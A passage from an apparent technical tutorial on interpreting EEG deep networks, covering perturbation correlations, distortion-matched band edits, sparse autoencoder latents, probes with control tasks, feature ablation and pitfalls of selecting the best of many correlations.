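A perturbation correlation is a linear correlation, so it can be zero even when the output depends on the edited feature. Suppose a score is the squared difference between alpha amplitude on the left and right of the head, (L − R)². A small increase ε on the left changes the score by about 2(L − R)ε. If L − R is 1 in half the trials and −1 in the other half, the change is about 2ε in one half and −2ε in the other. The correlation over all trials is then zero, even though the score depends only on these two amplitudes. Taking the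 absolute value of the correlation afterwards leaves it at zero, but calculating the correlation separately for each class reveals the dependence if the two halves correspond to different movements.

Some effects appear only when two features change together. If the change in a score is the product of the noise at two electrodes, it is uncorrelated with the noise at either electrode in any trial. Detecting the effect requires correlating the change with that product, but 64,128 amplitudes form about two billion pairs. Grouping electrodes into regions and frequencies into bands leaves few enough pairs to test.

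Redundant features can also mask each other's effects. If the network takes the larger of two equal alpha measurements, as max pooling does with neighbouring values, lowering either one alone doesn't change the output. For these reasons, a perturbation correlation of zero doesn't show that the network ignores a feature.

### Equal edits have more than one definition

A comparison between frequency bands is fair only if the edits are equally large, and whether they are depends on how one measures size. Suppose a score is the alpha amplitude plus five times the gamma amplitude, and typical amplitudes are 10 for alpha and 1 for gamma. Adding 0.1 to each amplitude changes the score by 0.1 through alpha and 0.5 through gamma, so gamma seems five times as important. Raising each by 2% changes the score by 0.2 through alpha and 0.1 through gamma, so alpha seems twice as important. The first comparison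 corresponds to the additive noise of 2017 and the second to the multiplicative noise of Hartmann and colleagues. Both comparisons are correct, but their frequency profiles are not interchangeable.

Removing a whole band makes the problem worse. *Spectral Considerations on Unsupervised Time-domain EEG Representation Learning with Deep Networks* (2026) notes that EEG usually has the most power in the alpha band and less at higher frequencies. Removing alpha therefore takes away far more of the signal than removing an equally wide band at higher frequencies. The band-stop test on the power-grid network had the same weakness.

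One remedy is to compare the edit with a control edit of the same size. In *Where Does EEG Sleep-Onset Forecasting Skill Arise?*, Amini, Alijanpour and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network to forecast from 30 seconds of EEG whether a person would enter the second stage of sleep within five minutes. They measured its skill by how much it improved on a constant forecast. Removing the frequencies from 0.5 to 4 Hz left 33% of this skill (interval 21% to 47%), while a control edit with matched energy left 97%, so the size of the edit alone can't explain the loss. Amini and colleagues claim only that the network is sensitive to this band, and draw no conclusion about what the network represents or about the physiology.

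### Removing alpha from the input of a sparse autoencoder

Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, measured how much a conclusion can change when the edits are made equal. They edited EEG recordings and observed the latents of sparse autoencoders rather than the units of a network. Researchers often name these latents after a concept when removing the concept changes their activity.

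A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that re-describes the outputs of a layer. It turns a list of d outputs, x, into a longer list of latents, z, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the original list from them. In the version called TopK, which *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) also applied to a network trained on neural data, only the k largest latents keep their values:

z = TopK(W₁(x − b) + c), x̂ = W₂z + b

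Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b and c to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Single units of a network often mix several features, but researchers hope each latent corresponds to a single feature, since only a few latents are active at a time.

Cao and colleagues used three large pretrained networks. CBraMod and REVE were trained on EEG, while DINOv3 was trained on images and received the EEG as a picture. The team trained a separate autoencoder with k = 32 for each combination of network, EEG dataset and depth. With three datasets and three depths, this made 27 configurations. They removed either the alpha band, from 8 to 12 Hz, or an equally wide control band, from 30 to 34 Hz. For each latent, they calculated how often it was active before and after the edit, then averaged the absolute changes over all latents. The response ratio is the average change after removing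 alpha divided by the average change after removing the control band.

The ratio was above 1 in all 27 configurations and averaged 7.33. This result is less clear than it first looked, because removing alpha had also changed the voltages much more, by factors of 8.25, 6.05 and 3.39 in the three datasets.

The team therefore matched the distortion of the two edits in every trial. They measured distortion as the sum of the squared voltage changes divided by the sum of the squared original voltages. They then mixed the more distorted signal with the original until both edits had the same distortion. This usually meant weakening the alpha edit. In the first dataset, the median trial lost only 12% of its alpha amplitude, while the control band disappeared completely.

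With matched edits, the average ratio fell to 1.42, the median was 1.24, and 19 of the 27 configurations remained above 1. The size of the edits had produced most of the apparent preference for alpha. What remained varied widely, as averages over the three depths show:

| Network | BCI Competition IV-2a | Imagined speech | Mental arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 1.12 | 2.10 | 1.02 |
| REVE | 1.62 | 2.36 | 1.46 |
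| DINOv3 | 0.82 | 1.39 | 0.86 |

The imagined-speech dataset accounts for much of the excess. Its average ratio is 1.95, compared with 1.15 over the other two datasets. Resampling the test subjects gave a range of 1.29 to 1.49, but this understates the uncertainty. The three test sets contained only 2, 4 and 15 people, and Cao and colleagues say that the range does not extend to new subjects. The 27 configurations also share recordings and networks, so they are not independent.

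The team also tried correcting the original ratio afterwards by dividing each response by the size of its edit. Dividing by the change in voltage gave an average of 1.32, close to the matched result. Dividing by the spectral energy removed gave 0.28, with every configuration below 1, so the control band seemed more important than alpha. Energy grows with the square of the change in voltage, so if a response grows in proportion to that change, dividing by energy will understate the effect of the larger edit.

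Even matching the distortion doesn't make the edits equal in every respect. Suppose a latent simply follows the total power of the signal and has no preference for alpha. If the alpha wave has amplitude A, removing a share λ of it produces a squared distortion proportional to λ²A² and lowers the power in proportion to (2λ − λ²)A². Completely removing a control wave of amplitude λA produces the same distortion but lowers the power only in proportion to λ²A². The response ratio for this latent would be

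(2λ − λ²)/λ² = 2/λ − 1,

which is about 16 for λ = 0.12. For a latent that follows the sum of the two amplitudes, the ratio would be 1. The observed average of 1.42 shows that the latents as a whole did not behave like power meters, but a ratio somewhat above 1 could come from a partial response to total power.

### Alpha latents on unedited recordings

If a latent represents alpha power, its activity should also follow alpha power in unedited recordings. Cao and colleagues selected latents that had reacted more strongly to the removal of alpha than of five other bands and were comparatively insensitive to the loss of electrodes. They then correlated these latents' activity with alpha's share of each trial's total power.

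The average correlation was −0.073, and it was negative in 23 of the 27 configurations, so the selected latents did not, on average, become more active as alpha power rose. Their average absolute correlation was 0.143, compared with 0.101 for other latents that were active equally often. It was higher for the selected latents in all 27 configurations, but the difference is small, because these correlations correspond to only about 2% and 1% of the variance.

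These numbers don't rule out latents that represent alpha in some other way, for example at one electrode, in short bursts or at a particular phase. The selection was also flawed because the team used full-strength edits without matching the distortion, so some of the chosen latents may have reacted to the size of the alpha edit and not to alpha.

Cao and colleagues summarise what each kind of evidence supports in an "evidence-to-claim" map:

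| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | Result for alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Activity changes after an edit | Sensitivity to that edit | Supported |
| Activity changes more than after one control edit of equal distortion | Greater sensitivity than to that control | Supported on average |
| Activity changes more than after many different edits of equal size | Specificity | Not tested |
| Activity varies with the feature in unedited data | Association | Weak, with mixed signs |

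The study doesn't address whether changing a latent would alter a later decision. The map also still needs testing on features whose meaning is known beforehand.

### From sensitivity to specificity

A filter that measures the signal's total power is sensitive to alpha, because alpha contributes to the total. But it isn't an alpha filter, because it responds to every other band as well. Specificity requires evidence that equally large edits to other features have much smaller effects. A single control band can't provide this, because the latents might respond as strongly to a band at 5 or 20 Hz as they do to alpha.

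The 2017 frequency profile comes closer to such a test because it compares all frequencies at once. Adding noise of the same variance to every amplitude produces the same average squared distortion at each frequency, so the alpha peak can't be the result of larger changes at alpha frequencies. It could still reflect sensitivity to total power. If power is proportional to the squared amplitude A², a small change ε in the amplitude changes power in proportion to Aε. A network that measured only total power would therefore be most sensitive where the signal is strongest, and its profile would also have an alpha peak. The gamma peak is better evidence of specificity, because EEG power is low at those frequencies and a measure of total power would hardly respond to changes there.

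To test a single filter, one could change alpha power in small steps, within the range found in real trials, and plot the filter's output at each step. The curve should agree with the one from unedited trials. If the output follows alpha power in unedited trials but hardly changes when only alpha power is edited, the filter probably responds to something that normally varies with alpha. Repeating the test with many other bands, with edits matched first for distortion and then for power, would show whether the filter's preference for alpha depends on how the size of an edit is measured.

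## Testing many features and many filters together

A network can measure alpha power accurately without having a single filter that does. Suppose 40 filters have uncorrelated outputs of equal variance, and alpha power is proportional to their sum. Each output then has a correlation of only 1/√40, or 0.16, with alpha power, although adding up all 40 gives alpha power exactly. For uncorrelated outputs, the share of a feature's variance that they explain together is the sum of the squared correlations:

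R² = r₁² + r₂² + … + r_F²

Here 40 × 0.16² is about 1. In the correlation map, this layer would look like one that hardly responds to alpha at all.

Conversely, one filter can mix several features. If alpha and gamma power are independent and have equal variance, a filter that outputs 0.6 × alpha + 0.8 × gamma correlates at 0.6 with alpha power. Someone who measured only alpha would call it a mediocre alpha detector. A regression on both features predicts its output perfectly, and leaving out alpha lowers R² from 1 to 0.64. Such drops in R² measure each feature's contribution more fairly than single correlations do, but like partial correlations, they can mislead if the researcher has not measured the feature that matters.

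*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) represented each visual concept by a weighted combination of filters. Most concepts required several filters, and a single filter often helped to encode several concepts. Both patterns seem to be common in image networks.

### Forty filters and five frequency bands

The EEG networks of Dixen and colleagues show how far single correlations can understate what a layer contains. The low correlations described earlier, with standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.20 in the first dataset and 0.24 to 0.27 in the second, came from single filters. The team also used linear regression to reconstruct band power at each electrode from all 40 filters together. In the first dataset, R² at C3, an electrode over the left motor cortex, was around 0.8 for power between 10 and 12 Hz and below 0.6 for power between 8 and 10 Hz. At Cz, on the crown of the head, R² was higher for the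 8 to 10 Hz band.

The reconstructions were generally worse in the second dataset, although its single correlations were higher. Dixen and colleagues report 22 electrodes in the first dataset and three in the second, but their explanations don't fit these counts. They attribute the worse reconstructions to the second dataset's many electrodes, each of which would contribute little to the filters' outputs. That argument predicts worse reconstructions in the first dataset, which has 22. They also attribute low correlations to having only three electrodes, but the dataset with three had the higher correlations. Their argument about many electrodes does fit the correlations, since one electrode among 22 probably accounts for less of a filter's output than one among three.

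Redundancy among the filters might explain the poor reconstructions. Because the correlations average about zero, their mean square is roughly their squared standard deviation. Multiplying this by the 40 filters gives an average sum of squared correlations of 1.0 to 1.6 in the first dataset and 2.3 to 2.9 in the second. The sum can't exceed 1 if the filters' outputs are uncorrelated, so they must be correlated with each other, probably more so in the second dataset. Forty copies of one filter with a correlation of 0.7 would have a joint R² of only 0.49, whereas forty uncorrelated filters with correlations of 0.15 would reach 0.9. So single filters can correlate strongly with a feature even when all of them together reconstruct it poorly. The second dataset's task also has only two classes, compared with four in the first, and a network may discard more band power when the task is easier.

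Band power has one value per trial in this study, so every correlation is across trials. A filter that tracked each burst of alpha within a trial could have the same coefficient as one that only distinguished trials with strong alpha from trials with weak alpha. The trials came from nine subjects, all of whom appeared in both training and test data. If half the variance in alpha power lay between subjects, a regression that identified each subject and predicted that person's average would reach an R² of 0.5 without tracking any change from one trial to the next. Subtracting each subject's mean from the outputs and the features first would rule this out.

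### Linear probes and control tasks

A regression that predicts a known quantity from a layer's outputs is a linear probe. Given the outputs h of one window and the feature z, it finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

Σ(z − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

over the training windows. The second term is the ridge penalty, which keeps the weights small so that the probe doesn't fit chance patterns. The researcher chooses λ on a second set of data and calculates R² on a third.

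A probe with a high score may have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, demonstrated this with ELMo, a language network. Their probes predicted whether a word was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. Most words usually belong to the same category, so a probe that could identify the word might simply memorise its category. As a control, the researchers gave each distinct word a random category, kept that category wherever the word occurred and trained the same kind of probe on the random labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

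| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe was hardly more accurate than the linear one but could memorise far more. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from making words easier to identify.

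The control labels must follow a rule that a probe could learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, but if every occurrence of a word had its own random label, no probe could do better than chance on new sentences. In EEG, the labels could depend on the subject, the movement class or the time since the arrow appeared, instead of on the word. Giving every combination of class and window position its own random value would test how well a probe can recognise those combinations. A high score would mean that the probe could predict each class's average alpha power without reading alpha power itself.

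*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used such a control when testing probes that predicted whether patching in a particular internal state of a language model would succeed. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. The study therefore also compared successes and failures at the same position. All 50 probes for the main layers still outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

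For continuous features such as band power, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) suggests shuffling the target values and calculating

1 − probe error / control error.

If the errors are squared and the probe trained on shuffled values can only predict the mean, this is R². For EEG, whole trials are again the better unit to shuffle. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did the equivalent for symbol sequences by swapping all the labels of one sequence with those of another. In a task with nested brackets, the control probes scored between 24.15% and 24.32%, about the same as the 24.23% expected from knowing the position alone, while the real probes reached 100%.

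Low selectivity is harder to interpret, because a layer that makes words easy to identify helps the probe with the control task as well as the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes read a random network instead of a trained one. If the probe alone had been responsible for that accuracy, changing the network should have made little difference. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is therefore still useful alongside a control task.

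Even a selective probe shows only that the layer encodes the feature, since later layers may not use it. A probe can also fail on a feature that the network does use. For example, a linear probe can't compute alpha power from an alpha wave, but a later layer could do so by squaring the wave.

### Sixty-three features in three pretrained networks

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) combined probes with a test of use. It examined CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM, three large networks that had learned from unlabelled EEG before researchers fitted a classifier to their outputs for each clinical task. The five tasks were detecting depression, detecting stress during mental arithmetic, sleep staging, seizure detection and distinguishing types of seizure recording. The 63 features came in six families:

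| Family | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral power and shape | 16 | Alpha power |
| Relations between electrodes | 14 | Coherence in the theta band |
| Changes of amplitude over time | 11 | Variability of the delta envelope |
| Shape of the waveform | 10 | Number of zero crossings |
| Complexity | 7 | Entropy of rising and falling patterns |
| Coupling between frequency bands | 5 | Correlation of delta and gamma envelopes |

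Three networks, five tasks and 63 features make 945 combinations. For features measured at single electrodes, the study summarised the values across electrodes by their mean, spread, quartiles and maximum. The study can therefore show that a network encodes alpha power in general, but not where on the scalp that power was measured.

For each combination, a ridge probe predicted the feature from the 200 outputs of each of the network's 12 layers. A feature counted as encoded if its best R² on validation data reached 0.04 and exceeded the scores for shuffled and random targets by at least 0.01. Of the combinations tested, 847 (89.6%) met both conditions. The 0.04 threshold is low, equivalent to a correlation of 0.2, but the spectral features had a median R² between 0.7 and 0.85.

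The criterion was also too strict in requiring the best layer to beat the second best by 0.002, because a feature that two layers encoded equally well could count as not encoded. More importantly, neither control was an untrained network. Random filters also pass on band power, so the high scores don't show that the networks learned these features.

To test use, the study removed each encoded feature from the layer where its probe worked best and measured how much worse the network did its task. For a feature with one value per recording, the covariances between the feature and the 200 outputs define a direction u, scaled to length 1. The edit subtracts the outputs' component along it:

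h′ = h − u (u·(h − h̄))

On the data used to calculate u, the edited outputs no longer covary with the feature, so no linear probe can recover it from them. The edited outputs then pass through the rest of the network. The method is a simplified version of LEACE, which removes a feature while changing the outputs as little as possible.

In the study, a feature counted as "representation-causal" if removing it reliably reduced performance on the test data, and by more than removing randomly chosen directions did. Features met this test in 648 of the 945 combinations (68.6%). In another 199 (21.1%), the feature was encoded but did not meet the test, and in 98 (10.4%) it was not encoded. Of the 63 features, 50 met the test in all three networks in at least two tasks.

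These figures probably overstate how many separate features the networks use, because removing one feature also damages others correlated with it. Suppose a layer outputs alpha and beta power, which have a correlation of 0.6, and the network uses only beta. Removing alpha leaves beta − 0.6 × alpha, up to a constant factor. What remains has a correlation of 0.8 with beta power, so the network's performance may well drop even though it never used alpha. The full LEACE method would have the same effect here, because it also removes every linear trace of alpha from the layer's beta output.

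Grouping similar features does not solve this. The study merged features with correlations above 0.8 within each family and found that the average effect per family hardly changed. But a correlation of 0.6 is enough to cause the problem in the example, and features in different families can also vary together. For seizure detection with LaBraM, removing any one of the 63 features counted as harmful, but the network is unlikely to have relied on each of them separately.

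The comparison with random directions was also weak. Six random directions out of 200 contain 3% of the outputs' variance on average, but the directions that covary with band power may contain much more, in which case removing them changes the outputs more. The study also tried directions calculated from shuffled feature values. These would have been a fairer control, because chance covariances tend to be largest for the outputs that vary most, but their results did not affect the study's conclusion.

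Some of the largest effects look like a general breakdown of the classifier. In the seizure-type task, LaBraM's score was 0.700, and six features shared the largest drop, 0.529. This leaves 0.171, about what a classifier would score by always giving the same answer in a task with three equally common classes. If that is what happened, the edits made the classifier useless, and the size of the drop is weak evidence about any one feature. The study reports the tie as saturation of the score. *Refit the Probe* warns against a related inference in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

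### How much of the performance the features recover

The third method asked whether the confirmed features could replace the network. The study trained a simple classifier on them and compared it with the network and with the same classifier on random numbers:

closure = (confirmed features − random numbers) / (network − random numbers)

The average over the 15 pairs of network and task was 0.793, so the confirmed features recovered about 79% of the networks' advantage over random numbers. The study also reports the scores of a classifier that received only the power in five frequency bands, but it doesn't calculate closure for them. Doing so changes the picture:

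| Task | Network's score | Closure, confirmed features | Closure, band power only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.990 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Sleep staging | 0.783 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Seizure detection | 0.921 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Seizure type | 0.799 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Stress | 0.826 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Average | | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The values are averages over the three networks. Band power alone recovered slightly more than the confirmed features. The confirmed features clearly helped only in sleep staging, and they made the classifier worse in the two seizure tasks, perhaps because it had too many inputs for the amount of data. The seizure-type task had only 109 training examples.

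High closure therefore shows only that the confirmed features suffice for similar scores, not that the networks use them. In 2017, for example, FBCSP nearly matched the deep network using band power. Low closure is more informative because it means the simple classifier lacks something the network has. This could be a feature missing from the list or a nonlinear combination of listed features.

### Scoring a description of a unit

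Single units still matter when a researcher wants to name what a particular unit does. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined the scores researchers use to judge such names. A common method is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the name fits. For a unit that responds to cats and dogs, "pets" would get a perfect score, but so would "animals", because every picture of a cat or dog also shows an animal.

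The team proposed two tests that any score should pass. Both start with a correct description of the unit and a list of the inputs it applies to. The missing-labels test removes a random half of these inputs from the list, which makes the description too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the list by adding randomly chosen inputs, which makes the description too broad. A score passes if it falls by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units in both tests.

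Of 18 scores, five passed: Pearson's correlation, cosine similarity and three measures of overlap (F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision–recall curve). Correlation fell for 99.4% of units in the first test and 99.9% in the second. In another comparison, it was also the best at separating right from wrong descriptions of units whose function was known. Cosine similarity came a close second, but adding a constant to a unit's outputs can badly distort it without changing the correlation.

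The correlation coefficient shows that a description of a unit is wrong, but not whether the description is too narrow or too broad. If a unit outputs 1 for a rare concept and 0 otherwise, its correlation with the correct labels is 1. The correlation falls to about 1/√2, or 0.71, if half the correct labels are missing, and also if an equal number of false labels is added to them. The same happens with frequency bands. If alpha and beta power are independent and have equal variance, a filter that measures their sum has a correlation of 0.71 with alpha power, and a filter that measures only alpha power has the same correlation with the sum.

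The choice of inputs also matters. When half the sample consisted of the inputs with the strongest activations and half of random ones, correlation failed the extra-labels test because it fell for only 60% of units. An EEG researcher who examines only the windows with the highest outputs runs the same risk. Hartmann and colleagues fitted sine waves to the windows behind each filter's top 10% of outputs, which can reveal what those windows have in common but not how often the filter receives the same waves and hardly responds.

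Rank correlation failed both tests because most inputs neither contained the concept nor activated the unit, and the order of these inputs dominated the result. Ranks are more useful for EEG because band power has a meaningful value in every window.

Oikarinen and colleagues call passing their tests "necessary (not sufficient)" for a reliable score. The tests add or remove labels but never substitute a different concept that tends to occur with the right one, so they can't show whether a filter that correlates with alpha power detects alpha power or computes beta power instead. The framework also covers only how a unit responds to inputs. The team leaves the effect of the unit's output on the network's decision to other methods.

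### The best match among thousands

If a researcher picks the highest of many scores, even a good score can produce a bad description. The four blocks of the deep EEG network have 375 filters. With 128 electrodes and three frequency bands, the map for one subject contains 375 × 128 × 3 = 144,000 coefficients, and the maps for fourteen subjects contain about two million. Each additional band or feature adds 48,000 coefficients per subject.

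Among so many coefficients, some will be large by chance. If no filter is related to any feature, the typical largest absolute correlation is:

| Independent pairs of values | Standard deviation of one coefficient | Largest of 1,000 | Largest of 144,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,760 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The calculation treats the coefficients as independent, but those for neighbouring electrodes are nearly identical, so the map contains fewer separate comparisons than cells. This lowers the largest correlation expected by chance only slightly, because that maximum grows slowly with the number of comparisons. The number of independent pairs behind each coefficient matters much more, and slow drifts can reduce it to a few dozen. With so few pairs, a correlation of 0.6 between a filter's output and alpha power might be just the largest of 144,000 chance correlations.

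The usual correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here it would require a P value below 0.05/144,000, or about 0.0000003, and a shuffling test would need almost three million shuffles to produce a P value that small. A threshold based on the largest coefficient in each shuffled map needs only a few hundred shuffles.

Selection also exaggerates real relationships. Suppose 100 filters all have a true correlation of 0.3 with alpha power, and the recording contains 50 independent pairs. The highest observed correlation will typically be about 0.58. A researcher who reported only that filter would conclude that the network has a specialised alpha detector, even though all 100 filters are equally weakly correlated with alpha power. On new data, the same filter's correlation would be around 0.3.

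The researcher therefore needs to confirm the best match on data not used in the search, first fixing the filter, frequency band, electrode and expected sign, and then calculating one coefficient. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise recommend evaluating a description on different data from those used to produce it. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* followed this rule for its probes by choosing the layer and penalty on validation data and reporting the test results separately. Its training, validation and test sets also contained different people.

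Random windows from the same recording would be poor confirmation, since they share its drifts and may overlap with the windows used in the search. The last two runs of the High-Gamma Dataset are better, but they last only about twenty minutes, so if alpha power drifts over five minutes, they contain about four independent stretches of that drift. A recording from another day, run through the same trained network, would be more convincing. Filters in different subjects' networks don't correspond, so a new subject can confirm that such networks tend to have an alpha filter but not that this filter is one.

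Confirming a match on a second recording protects against chance, but not against features that vary together. If the alpha and beta bands are still correlated on the second day, a filter that responds to beta will match alpha again. Calculating the filter's correlation with beta on the new recording as well would show that beta is the better match, provided the researcher included beta among the features.
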